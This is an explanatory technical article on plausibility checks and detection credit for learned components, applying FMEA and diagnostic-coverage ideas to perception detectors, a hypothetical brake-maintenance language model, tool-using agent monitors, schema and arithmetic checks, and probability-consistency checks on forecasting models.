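# Plausibility checking for learned components whose outputs obey no physical laws

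## Plausibility checks, silent failures and detection credit

A plausibility check tests whether an output could be right while the system is in use, without access to the right answer. It compares the output with a rule that every correct output must obey, or with a second source of information, and raises a flag when the two disagree. Engineers have long used such checks on sensors and control software. Safety analysts give the checks credit by counting a failure that a check would catch in time as less of a risk than one that nobody would notice. It is less clear how much credit a check deserves when it monitors a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network detector, a language model or a trained planner.

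A neural network that finds cars in camera images places a car 20 metres ahead in one frame and 50 metres ahead in the next. If the camera takes ten frames a second, the car would have moved 30 metres in a tenth of a second, or 1,080 km/h, which is faster than any road car can travel. At least one of the positions must be wrong, and a few lines of code can detect this without the car's true position.

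The other output comes from a maintenance assistant, a language model in a workshop that looks after delivery vans. A technician types in a fault report and the assistant replies with the approved repair procedure. Today's report concerns a brake pedal that sinks slowly while the driver holds it down, a typical sign of a worn master cylinder (the part that turns pedal force into hydraulic pressure). The assistant replies, fluently, with the procedure for bleeding air from the brake lines. That procedure exists, the workshop has approved it, and it concerns brakes. It is also the wrong one, and a technician who follows it may send the van back on the road with a failing master cylinder. (The assistant, the workshop and all the counts given for them are invented.)

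The usual tests for bad data catch the detector's error but not the assistant's. NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025), a set of course slides, lists three ways to judge whether a value is reasonable: it lies within simple bounds, near the previous value or trend, or near the value that a model predicts. The detector's error passes the bounds test, since a car could well be 50 metres ahead, but fails the other two. The assistant's error also passes the bounds test, because the procedure is on the approved list. The other two tests can't be applied to it. Each fault report is a new question, so there is no previous value to compare with, and no equation predicts the right procedure from the words of the report, which is why the workshop needs a language model.

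The assistant's error is a silent failure, a wrong output that looks normal and raises no alarm. Detectors also fail silently, because physical plausibility checks catch only some of their errors. For example, if a detector consistently places a car two metres from its true position, the car's apparent motion breaks no law of motion.

### How an FMEA treats a silent failure

Many industries record such risks in worksheets, using a method called failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), from the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA), sets out the method in seven steps. A team fixes the scope, lists the elements of the system, assigns functions to them, works out how each function can fail and what follows, rates the risks, decides on measures, and documents the result. For software, VDA advises teams to analyse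 functions and logical failures rather than lines of code. This suits a language model, whose weights nobody could review one by one.

One row of the worksheet for the assistant would look roughly like this. The function is to name the approved procedure for a reported fault. The failure mode is naming an approved procedure for a different fault, and the effect is that the original fault stays in the van. A possible cause is that the model's training reports describe the two faults in similar terms.

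The team then rates the row from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence and detection, with 10 the worst. Omnex's *System FMEA / DFMEA / DVP&R* (2019) is a training course on the handbook that the German association shares with its American counterpart, AIAG. In the course's rating tables, severity 10 covers any effect on the safe operation of a vehicle, such as brake failure. Occurrence 10 covers the first application of a new technology without operating experience, so a workshop's first language model would probably start near 10. Omnex also warns against comparing ratings between teams, because they are subjective.

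Silence affects the detection rating most. An example scale for detection in service, published by Accendo Reliability (2018), assigns rank 10 to failures that are not detectable in service and rank 9 to those that somebody might find during an unplanned inspection with the system offline. The wrong brake procedure belongs at one of these two ranks. A supervisor might read the job sheet and object, but otherwise the next sign of the error is the van's behaviour on the road. The rating doesn't depend on how often the assistant errs. If the errors are always silent, an assistant that is wrong once in ten thousand answers deserves the same poor detection rating as one that is wrong once in ten.

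An FMEA can also miss a silent failure. VDA points out that the method covers only the functions and states the team knows about when it does the analysis, which leaves out unspecified or unmodelled states. A team that lists only "assistant gives no answer" and "assistant gives a garbled answer" in its worksheet has left out silent failures, because any technician would notice both of these unaided.

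### Detection before release and monitoring in operation

The detection rating in a design FMEA covers only tests on the design. Omnex defines it as an estimate of how reliably a control demonstrates the failure "before the item is released for production". For example, running the assistant on 2,000 old fault reports with known answers, before any technician sees it, is a detection control.

When such a test reveals a weak bracket in a conventional part, the team redesigns the bracket and the failure is gone. For a learned component, the test usually produces an error rate. The team learns that the assistant is wrong on, say, 5% of old reports, retrains it, lowers the figure a little, and eventually releases it knowing that it will be wrong some of the time. Only a check during operation can show the technician whether the answer now on the screen is one of the wrong ones.

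The 2019 handbook has a separate analysis for checks in operation, the supplemental FMEA for monitoring and system response (FMEA-MSR). Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that it keeps the severity rating but replaces occurrence with frequency and detection with monitoring. SAE International added the same supplement to its own standard, *Potential Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) Including Design FMEA, Supplemental FMEA-MSR* (2021). Plausibility checks belong in this analysis, and VDA lists inadequate ones among the weaknesses that an FMEA-MSR of software should look for, along with faulty state transitions and missing reactions.

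VDA QMC's *FMEA Alignment VDA and AIAG* (2018), a presentation of the draft handbook, gives the monitoring scale in full. At rating 10, the system cannot detect the failure at all, or cannot do so within the fault tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can persist before harm becomes possible. At 3, the system detects the failure automatically and responds within that interval with high probability. At 1, it always does so, under any operating condition. The team uses the action priority tables, which combine this rating with the other two, to determine how urgently it must act.

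Two features of the scale matter for the assistant. The first is the time available for detection. A car's detector may have a fraction of a second before a wrong position leads to wrong braking, whereas a check on the assistant has from the moment the answer appears until the van leaves the workshop. That may be an hour or more, so the check can be slow and still be in time. The second is that the middle ratings allow for detection by the driver as well as by the system. In the workshop the technician takes the driver's place, and an experienced one may well know that a sinking pedal points to the master cylinder. But the technicians who rely on the assistant most are likely not to know this, so it would be rash to base a good rating on their catching the error.

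Monitoring can reduce the harm from a component's failures, but it does not improve the component itself. VDA notes that an FMEA-MSR has no influence on how often malfunctions occur, and assesses only their effects and the strategies for catching them. According to Quality Training Portal, a system that detects a failure can remove its effect or make it less severe. In the assistant's case, the assistant is still wrong as often as before, but the wrong procedure is stopped before it reaches the van. Detection credit is the reduction in assessed risk that an analyst grants for this reason.

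### Coverage

To grant credit in proportion, an analyst needs a number for how much a check catches. Functional safety engineers use diagnostic coverage, or simply coverage. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide to machine control systems from the German statutory accident insurers, defines it as the proportion of detected dangerous failures among all conceivable dangerous failures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum \lambda_{DD}}{\sum \lambda_{DD} + \sum \lambda_{DU}}$$

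Here λ is a failure rate, DD stands for dangerous and detectable, and DU for dangerous and undetectable. The sums run over rates, so each failure mode is weighted by how often it happens. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's dangerous answers contains a procedure number that does not exist, and a lookup in the workshop's register catches all of these. The other nine contain a real procedure for the wrong fault, and the lookup catches none of them. Its coverage is then 10%, even though it catches one of the two failure modes.

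For a learned component, the same quantity is the share of harmful wrong outputs that the check flags in time, P(flagged | wrong). It is easy to confuse with two other figures that developers like to report. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be justified. Accuracy is the share of all outputs, right and wrong, that the check sorts correctly. Take 1,000 answers from the assistant, of which 50 are wrong and all 50 are dangerous:

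| Check | Answers flagged | Wrong answers among them | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flags anything | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined | 95.0% |
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 10% | 100% | 95.5% |
| Moderate | 40 | 30 | 60% | 75% | 97.0% |
| Strict | 200 | 48 | 96% | 24% | 84.6% |

A check that flags nothing is 95% accurate because most answers are right. The cautious check never raises a false alarm, but it lets through 45 of the 50 dangerous answers. The strict check has the lowest accuracy and precision in the table, but it is the only one that stops nearly all the dangerous answers. An analyst who reads "97% accurate" in a supplier's data sheet and enters 97% as coverage overstates the coverage by 37 percentage points.

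Coverage alone can mislead, since a check that flags every answer has 100% coverage but is useless. It must be reported with the false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that a check flags. The strict check flags 152 of 950 correct outputs, or 16%, and technicians who see that many needless warnings may well start to dismiss them.

Coverage also depends on which failures count as dangerous. DGUV counts a failure as dangerous only if it impairs the safety function. If the assistant sends a technician to replace a working master cylinder, the workshop wastes a part and an afternoon, but the brakes still work. Suppose that 20 of the 50 wrong answers are harmless in this way, and that the 30 the moderate check catches include all 20. The check has then caught 10 of the 30 dangerous answers, so its coverage is 33%.

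DGUV sorts coverage into four classes, following the 2015 edition of the machine safety standard ISO 13849-1: "none" below 60%, "low" from 60%, "medium" from 90% and "high" from 99%. The simplified calculation uses only the lower limit of each class, so a check with 85% measured coverage counts as 60%, and one with 55% counts as zero. The uneven steps make more sense in terms of what gets through. Of the assistant's 50 dangerous answers, a check at 60% lets 20 pass and a check at 90% lets 5 pass, while a check at 99% lets through one dangerous answer in every 2,000 answers. The fourth edition of the standard (ISO, 2023) still lists diagnostic coverage among the factors that affect the frequency of dangerous failures.

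### What a check needs before it earns credit

A high catch rate is not sufficient. DGUV attaches several conditions to any claim of coverage, and most of them apply readily to the assistant.

Detection must lead to a safe state in time. For a machine, this usually means stopping. For the assistant, it could mean that the software withholds the flagged answer and sends the fault report to a senior technician. Showing the wrong procedure with a small warning icon would be a weak substitute, since it relies on the technician to act. DGUV accepts reliance on manual intervention only in exceptional cases because experience shows that people often fail to act, whether from idleness, work pressure or poor information. The check must also run often enough. A plausibility check that tests every answer before the technician sees it meets this condition almost automatically.

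Separation is harder to achieve. DGUV wants the part that evaluates the test result to sit outside the channel under test, for example in a separate watchdog circuit, and it warns about common-cause failures, in which one cause disables two channels together. It estimates that redundancy loses almost all its benefit once the rate of these failures reaches 10% of a channel's dangerous failure rate. Physical distance and separate wiring help keep two circuits independent, but it is much less clear what keeps a language model independent of a check that relies on the same model or one with much the same training data.

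The coverage figure also depends on the application. DGUV cautions that the effectiveness of a given test can lie anywhere between 0 and 99%, even for familiar machine parts with published estimates. Analysts have less to go on for learned components. The general functional safety standard IEC 61508, as quoted in Schneider Electric's *DC*, defines coverage in terms of dangerous hardware failures, so applying it to a language model already extends the definition. According to the certification company TÜV Rheinland, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 allows designers to use artificial intelligence in safety-related controls but adds no requirements specific to it. VDA includes AI models in the scope of its volume and concedes that software in general has no standardised failure probabilities, so analysts have to rely on assumptions and experience. No table gives the coverage of a check on the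 maintenance assistant, so somebody has to measure it.

The detector's motion check is strong on these points because its rule comes from outside the network, holds for every correct output, and doesn't depend on how well the network was trained. What conditions must a check meet to earn credit, and can it meet them without physics? The assistant's outputs obey no physical laws, so any rule or second source must come from the structure of the task, the model's own repeated answers, the workshop's documents, or another model.

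## Why physical checks on perception earn credit

A car in traffic has no record of where the other cars really are, so a check on its perception must find errors indirectly. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists the errors of an object detector as missed objects, ghost objects, wrong classes and wrong sizes. To find them, engineers can compare the output with another sensor, with earlier outputs, or with domain knowledge such as Newton's laws. In practice, they check whether an object's motion over time stays within limits, whether a second sensor agrees, and whether the raw signal matches what the detected object should produce.

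### Limits on motion over time

The car that seemed to travel at 1,080 km/h failed the simplest motion check, but a working version needs a few more steps. The software first matches each detection in the new frame to one in the last frame, usually the closest one. It then moves each old position forward by the distance the object should have covered between frames, and raises a flag if the gap between this expected position and the new one exceeds a threshold.

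Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, built such a test, with a threshold of 2.5 metres, for Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. They assumed constant speed between detections because these usually came less than 30 milliseconds apart. Where a sensor gave no speed, they used the average for that class of object and adjusted the threshold to allow for the uncertainty.

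Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, apply a similar rule to the vehicle's own motion. Because its brakes have limited power, a run of acceleration readings beyond certain bounds points to a fault. Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020), in *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, mention similar checks, which compare a path's curvature with the sideways acceleration a vehicle can achieve and look for objects whose shapes overlap.

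In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) wrote rules like these as functions of at most 60 lines of code, which they called model assertions. Their "flicker" assertion fires when a car vanishes from a video and comes back within a set time. "Appear" fires when a car shows up only briefly, and "multibox" fires when three vehicle boxes overlap heavily. They inspected 50 randomly chosen alarms from each assertion by hand. The detector had made a real error in 96% of the flicker alarms, 88% of the appear alarms and all of the multibox alarms. It had made some of these errors with high confidence, so a monitor that checks only for low confidence would have missed them.

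These percentages measure precision and leave coverage unknown, because Kang and colleagues sampled only from the alarms and so excluded errors that raised none. Suppose the flicker assertion fires 100 times on a video and 96 of the alarms are right. Precision is 96% however many errors the detector made in the whole video, but coverage is 80% if it made 120 and 1% if it made 9,600. Estimating coverage would require labeling a random sample of all frames, including those without an alarm, and counting the errors.

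### Agreement with a second sensor

A second sensor can catch errors that persist from frame to frame. Many self-driving cars carry a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses to produce a 3D point cloud. Another assertion by Kang and colleagues projects the boxes found in the lidar data onto the camera image and raises an alarm when a box has no matching camera detection. Of the 50 alarms they sampled, 98% were right.

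Antonante and colleagues went further with Apollo, which detects obstacles separately by camera, lidar and radar and then fuses the results. They applied three tests to each of six pairs of these outputs. The first test counts the obstacles in the area both sensors cover and fails if the numbers differ. The second matches the obstacles and fails if any two matched obstacles are 2.5 metres or more apart. The third fails if matched obstacles have different classes, such as "car" and "cyclist". The 18 tests ran every 0.3 seconds.

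They ran the experiments in a driving simulator, which records the true position of every obstacle, so they could measure the share of failures caught, which a sample of alarms can't show. Most of their methods for interpreting the tests caught more than 80% of the failures, with a precision above 90%. This coverage figure is limited because it rests on at most a few hundred samples from staged scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, and counts every failure, harmful or not. Under the coverage classes that DGUV uses for machines, 80% would be "low".

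An analyst can't just take a better figure from ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, because, as Antonante and colleagues point out, it mostly concerns electronic systems rather than algorithms. A credit that holds for a broken wire or a stuck sensor reading may not hold for a neural network that works as designed and still misses a pedestrian.

### How many faults a set of checks can identify

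When a camera and a lidar disagree, at least one of them is wrong, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. If the car can identify the camera as the one that failed, it may be able to slow down and rely on its other sensors. It has fewer safe options if it can detect only that something has failed.

In their 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues borrowed a method from research on computers whose processors test one another. The method represents each module as a point and each test as an arrow from the tester to the module it tests. A working module's test results are always correct, while a faulty module may give any result. The system is *t*-diagnosable if the test results are always enough to identify exactly which modules are faulty, provided that no more than *t* of them are.

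Suppose five modules form a ring in which each tests the next, and module 1 fails module 5's test while every other test passes. If at most one module is faulty, it must be module 1. If two may be faulty, module 2 could be faulty too, because a faulty module 1 may have passed it wrongly. The same results fit a fault in module 1 alone and faults in both modules, so the ring can identify one fault but not two.

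A theorem from that earlier research gives the limit for any arrangement of $n$ modules. The system is $t$-diagnosable if and only if it meets three requirements:

- $n \geq 2t + 1$, so that the faulty modules are always a minority.
- At least $t$ other modules test each module.
- For every whole number $p$ from 0 to $t - 1$, any group of $n - 2t + p$ modules tests more than $p$ modules outside the group.

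For the ring, the first requirement would allow two faults, but each module has only one tester, so the second cuts the limit to one. Antonante and colleagues then analysed a system of 11 modules that works out a car's position from GPS, a map, lidar, cameras and motion sensors. Every module has at least two testers, which would allow two faults, but one group of eight modules tests only one module outside the group, and the third requirement is more than one. The whole system can therefore identify only one faulty module with certainty.

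Tests across time can raise the limit. In a smaller example with three modules observed at three instants, links between the instants raise it from one fault to three. But the method counts a module separately at each instant, so a module that stays faulty throughout counts as three faults. For lasting failures, the limit is still one module.

The maximum number of simultaneous failures a system can identify also depends on how far a passing test can be trusted. For the Apollo tests, Antonante and colleagues found that the maximum is five if every test always fails when anything it covers is wrong. It drops to three if a test may pass when everything it covers has failed at once, and to zero if a pass never rules out a failure.

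These numbers describe what the checks guarantee in the worst case, without any probabilities, so none of them is a coverage. A system may well detect that something is wrong without identifying the source. The numbers are most useful to an analyst early in a design, before there is any failure data, because they show which modules have too few independent checks.

### Predicting the raw signal

The tests on Apollo compare one detector's output with another's. A more demanding check calculates what the sensor should have received if the output were right and compares it with the actual measurement.

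Engert, Zaumseil and Brandmeier (2026), in *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar*, did this for a neural network that detects vehicles by radar. From a single measurement, the network outputs a box with a position, a length, a width and a heading, which is the direction the vehicle points in. The heading is especially important just before a crash, when the car's software must predict the other vehicle's path and prepare the airbags. Another vehicle may appear so suddenly that there is no time to track it over several frames, which rules out a motion check. The radar check needs only one frame:

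1. The software works out which sides of the predicted box face the radar.
2. It divides the sides into cells of 10 by 10 centimetres and computes how strong an echo each should return. The echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance and varies with the angle of the surface, and wheels reflect more strongly than bodywork.
3. It computes how many radar points each cell should produce. Wheels get extra points, because parts of a rolling tyre move at anything from zero to twice the speed of the car, and the radar separates echoes by speed.
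4. It compares the expected points with the measured ones by position, number and strength. The yardstick is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one distribution into the other.
5. It turns the box in steps of 1°, from 10° to one side to 10° to the other, and repeats the comparison for each of the 21 headings. It then scales the three distances, adds them up and keeps the heading with the lowest total.

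In one frame, the heading the network predicted scored about 1.7 on a scale from 0 to 3, where lower is better. The heading with the best score was 6° away, and a box turned to that heading followed the measured points visibly more closely.

Over 1,192 test frames, the average heading error fell by about 19%, from 3.50° to 2.84°. The share of frames with an error of 5° or more fell from 23.7% to 15.9%. The radar physics evidently supplied information that the network had not used.

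The study measures correction, not detection. The method always picks a heading and never raises a flag, so it has no coverage or false alarm rate. The drop in large errors from 23.7% to 15.9% therefore does not mean that the check caught a third of them. The drop is also a net change. The correction may have pushed some good headings past 5°, and it may have improved some bad ones without bringing them below 5°.

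Turning the method into an alarm would take more work. The scaling in the last step gives the best of the 21 headings a 0 and the worst a 1 on each of the three distances, separately for every frame. The total ranks the headings but doesn't show whether the best one fits the measurement, since even a ghost vehicle would have a best heading. An alarm would need the unscaled distances and a threshold well above the method's own error. When Engert and colleagues started from the true headings of 7,324 other frames, the method still turned them by 3.35° on average, so a small disagreement is weak evidence that the network is wrong. All the frames also show the same test vehicle, indoors, in front of a stationary radar, and the figures may differ for other vehicles in ordinary traffic.

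*Plausibility Verification For 3D Object Detectors Using Energy-Based Optimization* (Vivekanandan, Maier and Zöllner, 2022) describes a related check that does reject outputs. For each car that a network detects in a camera image, the check fits a standard car shape to the lidar points inside the predicted box. It also tests whether the box stands upright on the ground and whether its outline matches the one in the image. If the combined misfit is too large, it discards the car as a false detection. This can prevent needless braking, but the check starts from a predicted box, so it cannot find a car that the network has missed.

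### Four conditions for credit

Taken together, these checks suggest four conditions that a plausibility check should meet before an analyst grants it detection credit:

1. The rule comes from knowledge that is independent of the network.
2. Harmful errors tend to break the rule.
3. The check does not share the component's causes of failure.
4. The alarm comes in time for a safe reaction.

The laws of motion fully meet the first condition, but the radar check meets it less fully. Its formulas come from physics, but Engert and colleagues set some of its constants, including the reflectivity of wheels and bodywork, using the same frames that trained the network. If those frames are unrepresentative, both the network and the check may perform worse. Geissler and colleagues add that the relationships a check could use are often unknown or ambiguous, which can lower its coverage.

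The independent knowledge behind a check can also come from outside physics. Kang and colleagues tested a network that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in heart recordings. Cardiology guidelines require at least 30 seconds of signal for this diagnosis, so the assertion fires if the network's output switches to another class and back within 30 seconds. They sampled 50 of the alarms, and all were correct.

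A rule can be true and still catch few harmful errors. A motion check misses the constant two-metre error. It also fails to catch a parked lorry that the detector misses, because an object without a detection has no motion to check. Other errors break a rule but hardly matter. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change a car's behaviour, while missing a pedestrian can be catastrophic. An analyst should therefore measure a check against each harmful failure mode in the FMEA rather than against errors in general.

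The third condition is easiest to meet with sensors that work on different principles. Radar, for example, works well in darkness and bad weather, where a camera can fail. The software behind the sensors may still share weaknesses. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label, so a comparison between them passes. The car check by Vivekanandan and colleagues may have a similar weakness, because it takes the car's outline from a second neural network that processes the camera image. Glare could cause errors in both networks at once.

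A calculation can hide such shared failures. One model that Antonante and colleagues use for their tests treats each failure as a separate chance to raise the alarm. If a test notices a failure of the first detector with probability $p_1$ and a failure of the second with probability $p_2$, then, leaving false alarms aside, the chance of an alarm when both fail is

$$P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{both fail}) = 1 - (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2)$$

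With both probabilities at 80%, the formula gives a 96% chance of catching two failures, which is higher than the chance of catching one. But if both detectors miss the same pedestrian, their lists of obstacles agree and the test passes, so the true chance of catching the failures is close to zero. The formula may work well on average, as it did in the Apollo simulations, and still be badly wrong about the joint failures that matter most for safety.

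The time available for an alarm depends on the situation. Cheng and colleagues describe a car whose detector loses an object and whose monitor flags the loss a little later. The car keeps moving in the meantime, and if the delay is too long, even full braking can't prevent a collision. Some checks always involve a delay, such as a flicker check, which can fire only after the missing object is detected again.

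A simulated deer crossing shows how much the margin can vary with speed. In the Apollo simulation, the radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the mismatch raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second, about 30 km/h, and needed 1.4 seconds to stop, so it had ample time. The alarm came about 60 metres before the deer. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, the same brakes would need 75 metres to stop the car, so an alarm 60 metres away would come too late.

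The alarm also stopped for a few metres as the car approached. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and lidar both missed it, so there were no conflicting detections to trigger the alarm. A car that braked only while the alarm lasted would have released its brakes in front of the deer. In ten further runs at different times of day and in different weather, Antonante and colleagues saw no false alarms, and the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision.

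Even an early alarm earns little credit unless a safe reaction follows it. Ferreira and colleagues observe that handing control to a human driver can be hazardous when the situation needs a fast response, and that an emergency stop on a motorway may itself be dangerous. An analyst therefore has to assess the check together with the reaction.

### Where physics stops inside perception

Perception systems also produce outputs that physics hardly constrains. Ferreira and colleagues conclude from their survey of monitoring methods that a second sensor is very effective for tasks with a geometric component, such as locating objects, but that simple sensor signals cannot provide adequate monitoring for purely semantic tasks such as classification. They give the example of an emergency braking system that should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser can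 measure the distance to the object but can't distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle, and stopping for everything would avoid this error but make the car of little use.

Physics can still rule out some labels. An object that moves at 80 km/h or is four metres long isn't a pedestrian. But physical checks can miss the error when a network reads 80 on a speed limit sign that shows 30. The sign's position, size and distance may all be correct, and its radar echo doesn't depend on the number painted on it.

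When outputs obey no physical laws, the remaining checks are weaker. Antonante and colleagues quote a rule from earlier work that if a network labels an object a cyclist with a probability above 0.7, the object should keep that label, with a probability above 0.6, for the next five frames. This rule catches labels that change erratically but misses stable errors, such as a speed-limit sign that the network misreads as 80 in every frame. A second classifier may have learned the same mistake from similar data, and the network's own confidence is also of little help. Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) note in *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* that networks tend to produce confident but wrong results in unfamiliar situations, which limits any monitor that relies on their outputs. A map of speed limits might expose the misread sign, but somebody has to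 keep the map correct.

The maintenance assistant's choice of procedure is entirely of this semantic kind.

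## Rules that text, code and forecasts must obey

Text, code and forecasts must obey some rules, even though no laws of motion apply to them. For example, the lines of an invoice must add up to its total, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and working code must return the right result on a test case. These rules mostly meet the first of the four conditions for credit, because arithmetic and logic don't depend on how a network learned. The second condition, that harmful errors tend to break the rule, is much harder to meet. The weakest rules concern only the form of an output, and nearly every wrong answer satisfies them. The strongest require a machine-checked proof, which rules out every violation of the property it states but doesn't rule out other errors.

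### Format and schema

A schema specifies which fields an output must have, what type of value each field holds and sometimes which values are allowed. A schema check catches a missing field, text where a number belongs or, if the schema lists the allowed values, a procedure number that isn't in the workshop's register. It rarely raises a false alarm, because the receiving software usually can't use an output that breaks the schema.

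*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors a schema check misses. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared every field of each response with a verified answer. In one case the text supported "country music artist" but the response had "American country music artist", which any schema validator would accept. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which led the overall ranking, satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 46.9% of its responses were right in every field. A schema check would have flagged only 0.7% of its responses, and so at most about 1% of the wrong ones.

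The marking was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", so many of these errors would do no harm. But even if only a tenth of the wrong responses were harmful and all the schema failures were among them, coverage would be only about 13%, below DGUV's 60% minimum.

Developers can also enforce the schema while the model writes, by blocking any next piece of text that would break it. The output will then pass a later schema check, but its values may be as wrong as before. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the enforcement modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on complex schemas and found that accuracy could fall. Without enforcement, a model that has difficulty with a field can skip it or leave it empty, which the receiving software can detect. Enforcement may turn some of these visible failures into errors that go unnoticed.

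### A monitor for tool-using agents

A schema check is more useful when a model acts through other software. For example, an agent looks up the weather by writing a call that contains a tool's name and arguments, such as a city and a date. If the call breaks the tool's schema, the tool returns an error, and a monitor can count these errors.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a monitor of this kind on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The monitor withheld the agent's answer after the second schema or tool error in a task, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. The control was the same agent on the same tasks without the monitor.

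The monitor reduced wrong answers only a little more than withholding answers at random would have. With GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, it withheld a third of all answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Random abstention at the same rate would have brought the share down to 37.1%. The scoring was also crude, as it was based only on finding words from a short description of the task.

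Gurram then rescored the runs with a program that recomputed what the tools should have returned. The program could settle 475 tasks, of which the control had answered 331 wrongly and 144 correctly. The monitor had abstained on 186 of the 475. The control had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, whereas 186 tasks picked at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. If each abstention counts as a flag, the monitor flagged 100 of the 331 wrong answers (30% coverage) and 86 of the 144 correct ones (a 60% false alarm rate). These percentages are rough, because the two agents ran separately and even identical runs disagreed on about 15% of the labels, but they certainly don't justify crediting the monitor with detecting wrong answers.

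The monitor did catch execution errors. Under the crude scoring, the control was wrong on 85% of the tasks where the error count stopped the agent, compared with 56% of all tasks. For the rule about numbers, the figure was 24%, which is worse than chance, partly because the rule counted list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. Many of the execution errors occurred because the test set-up didn't specify which arguments each tool expected. When Gurram supplied this information to the agent, malformed calls largely disappeared and the error count fired on only 2.7% of runs.

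A call can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. In another experiment, Gurram intercepted the agent's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong but valid one. When London was replaced with Manchester, for example, the tool returned a normal weather report for the wrong city. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, this raised the share of wrong final answers from 52.4% to 74.5%. In a replay of 374 such corruptions, the error count flagged 3.2% of the corrupted runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without corruption, so it could not distinguish between them.

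A more specific rule would compare a call's arguments with the user's request and flag, for example, a call about Manchester when the user had asked about London. Such a check separated corrupted from clean runs in Gurram's data, but partly because the corruption had changed the very values that the check compares.

### Sums and identities

Arithmetic rules test the values themselves. Suppose a language model reads an invoice with lines of £120, £80 and £45 and a total of £245. If it misreads the 80 as 30, the lines add up to £195 and the check fails. If it swaps two of the amounts or reads another customer's invoice, the lines still add up to the total and the check passes.

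The check works only if the model copies the printed total or, better, if other software reads it. If the model instead adds up its own misread lines, it will report a total of £195, which matches those lines, so the check will miss the error.

Double-entry bookkeeping has the same strengths and gaps. Every transaction appears as a debit in one account and a credit in another, so the two sides must balance. Checking the balance catches a wrong amount on one side but misses the right amount in the wrong expense account.

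Check digits extend the idea to identifiers. An international bank account number contains two digits that depend on all the others, so a made-up number has about a 1% chance of passing, but the genuine number of the wrong supplier always passes. The check therefore deserves a lot of credit if a payment assistant's harmful errors are mostly invented account numbers, and almost none if they are mostly mix-ups between real suppliers.

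### Probability laws

Forecasts are hard to check because the right answer isn't known yet. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed instead testing whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. For example, some of GPT-4's forecasts had a sports record improving and later getting worse, which a record by definition cannot do.

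The simplest law is that the probabilities of an event A and its opposite add up to 1. Suppose a forecaster gives P(A) = 0.6 and, when asked separately, P(not A) = 0.5. One ticket pays £1 if A happens and another pays £1 if it doesn't. If the forecaster buys both at prices equal to its probabilities, it pays £1.10 and gets back £1 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when somebody can construct a Dutch book against it.

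The violation proves only that at least one of the two numbers is off by 5 percentage points or more, since the nearest coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence by this distance. It equals the profit that a bettor can guarantee per unit staked, here 10 pence on two £1 tickets.

Now take P(A) = 0.9 and P(not A) = 0.1. This pair is perfectly coherent. If events like A happen only 30% of the time, it is also a terrible forecast. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), makes the comparison precise:

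$$\text{stating } 0.9:\quad 0.3 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.7 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.57$$

$$\text{stating } 0.6:\quad 0.3 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 0.7 \times (0-0.6)^2 = 0.30$$

Lower scores are better, and always stating 0.5 would score 0.25. The check flags the forecaster with the smaller error and passes the other.

A usable check also needs a tolerance, since a model may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, score a pair $p = P(A)$ and $q = P(\text{not } A)$ by the profit that a bettor could guarantee in a particular type of betting market:

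$$V(p, q) = -2 \ln\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

A score of 0.01 or more counts as a violation. Forecasts of 0.9 for an event and 0.1 for its negation add up to 1 and score exactly 0. The pair 0.6 and 0.5 adds up to 1.1 and just fails, with a score of 0.0102. The pair 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but it scores 0.057 because the two numbers imply an 11% and a 1% chance of the same event.

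Paleka and colleagues tested the forecasts of eight language models against ten consistency rules. One rule requires that if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Another requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some rules but was weak for others.

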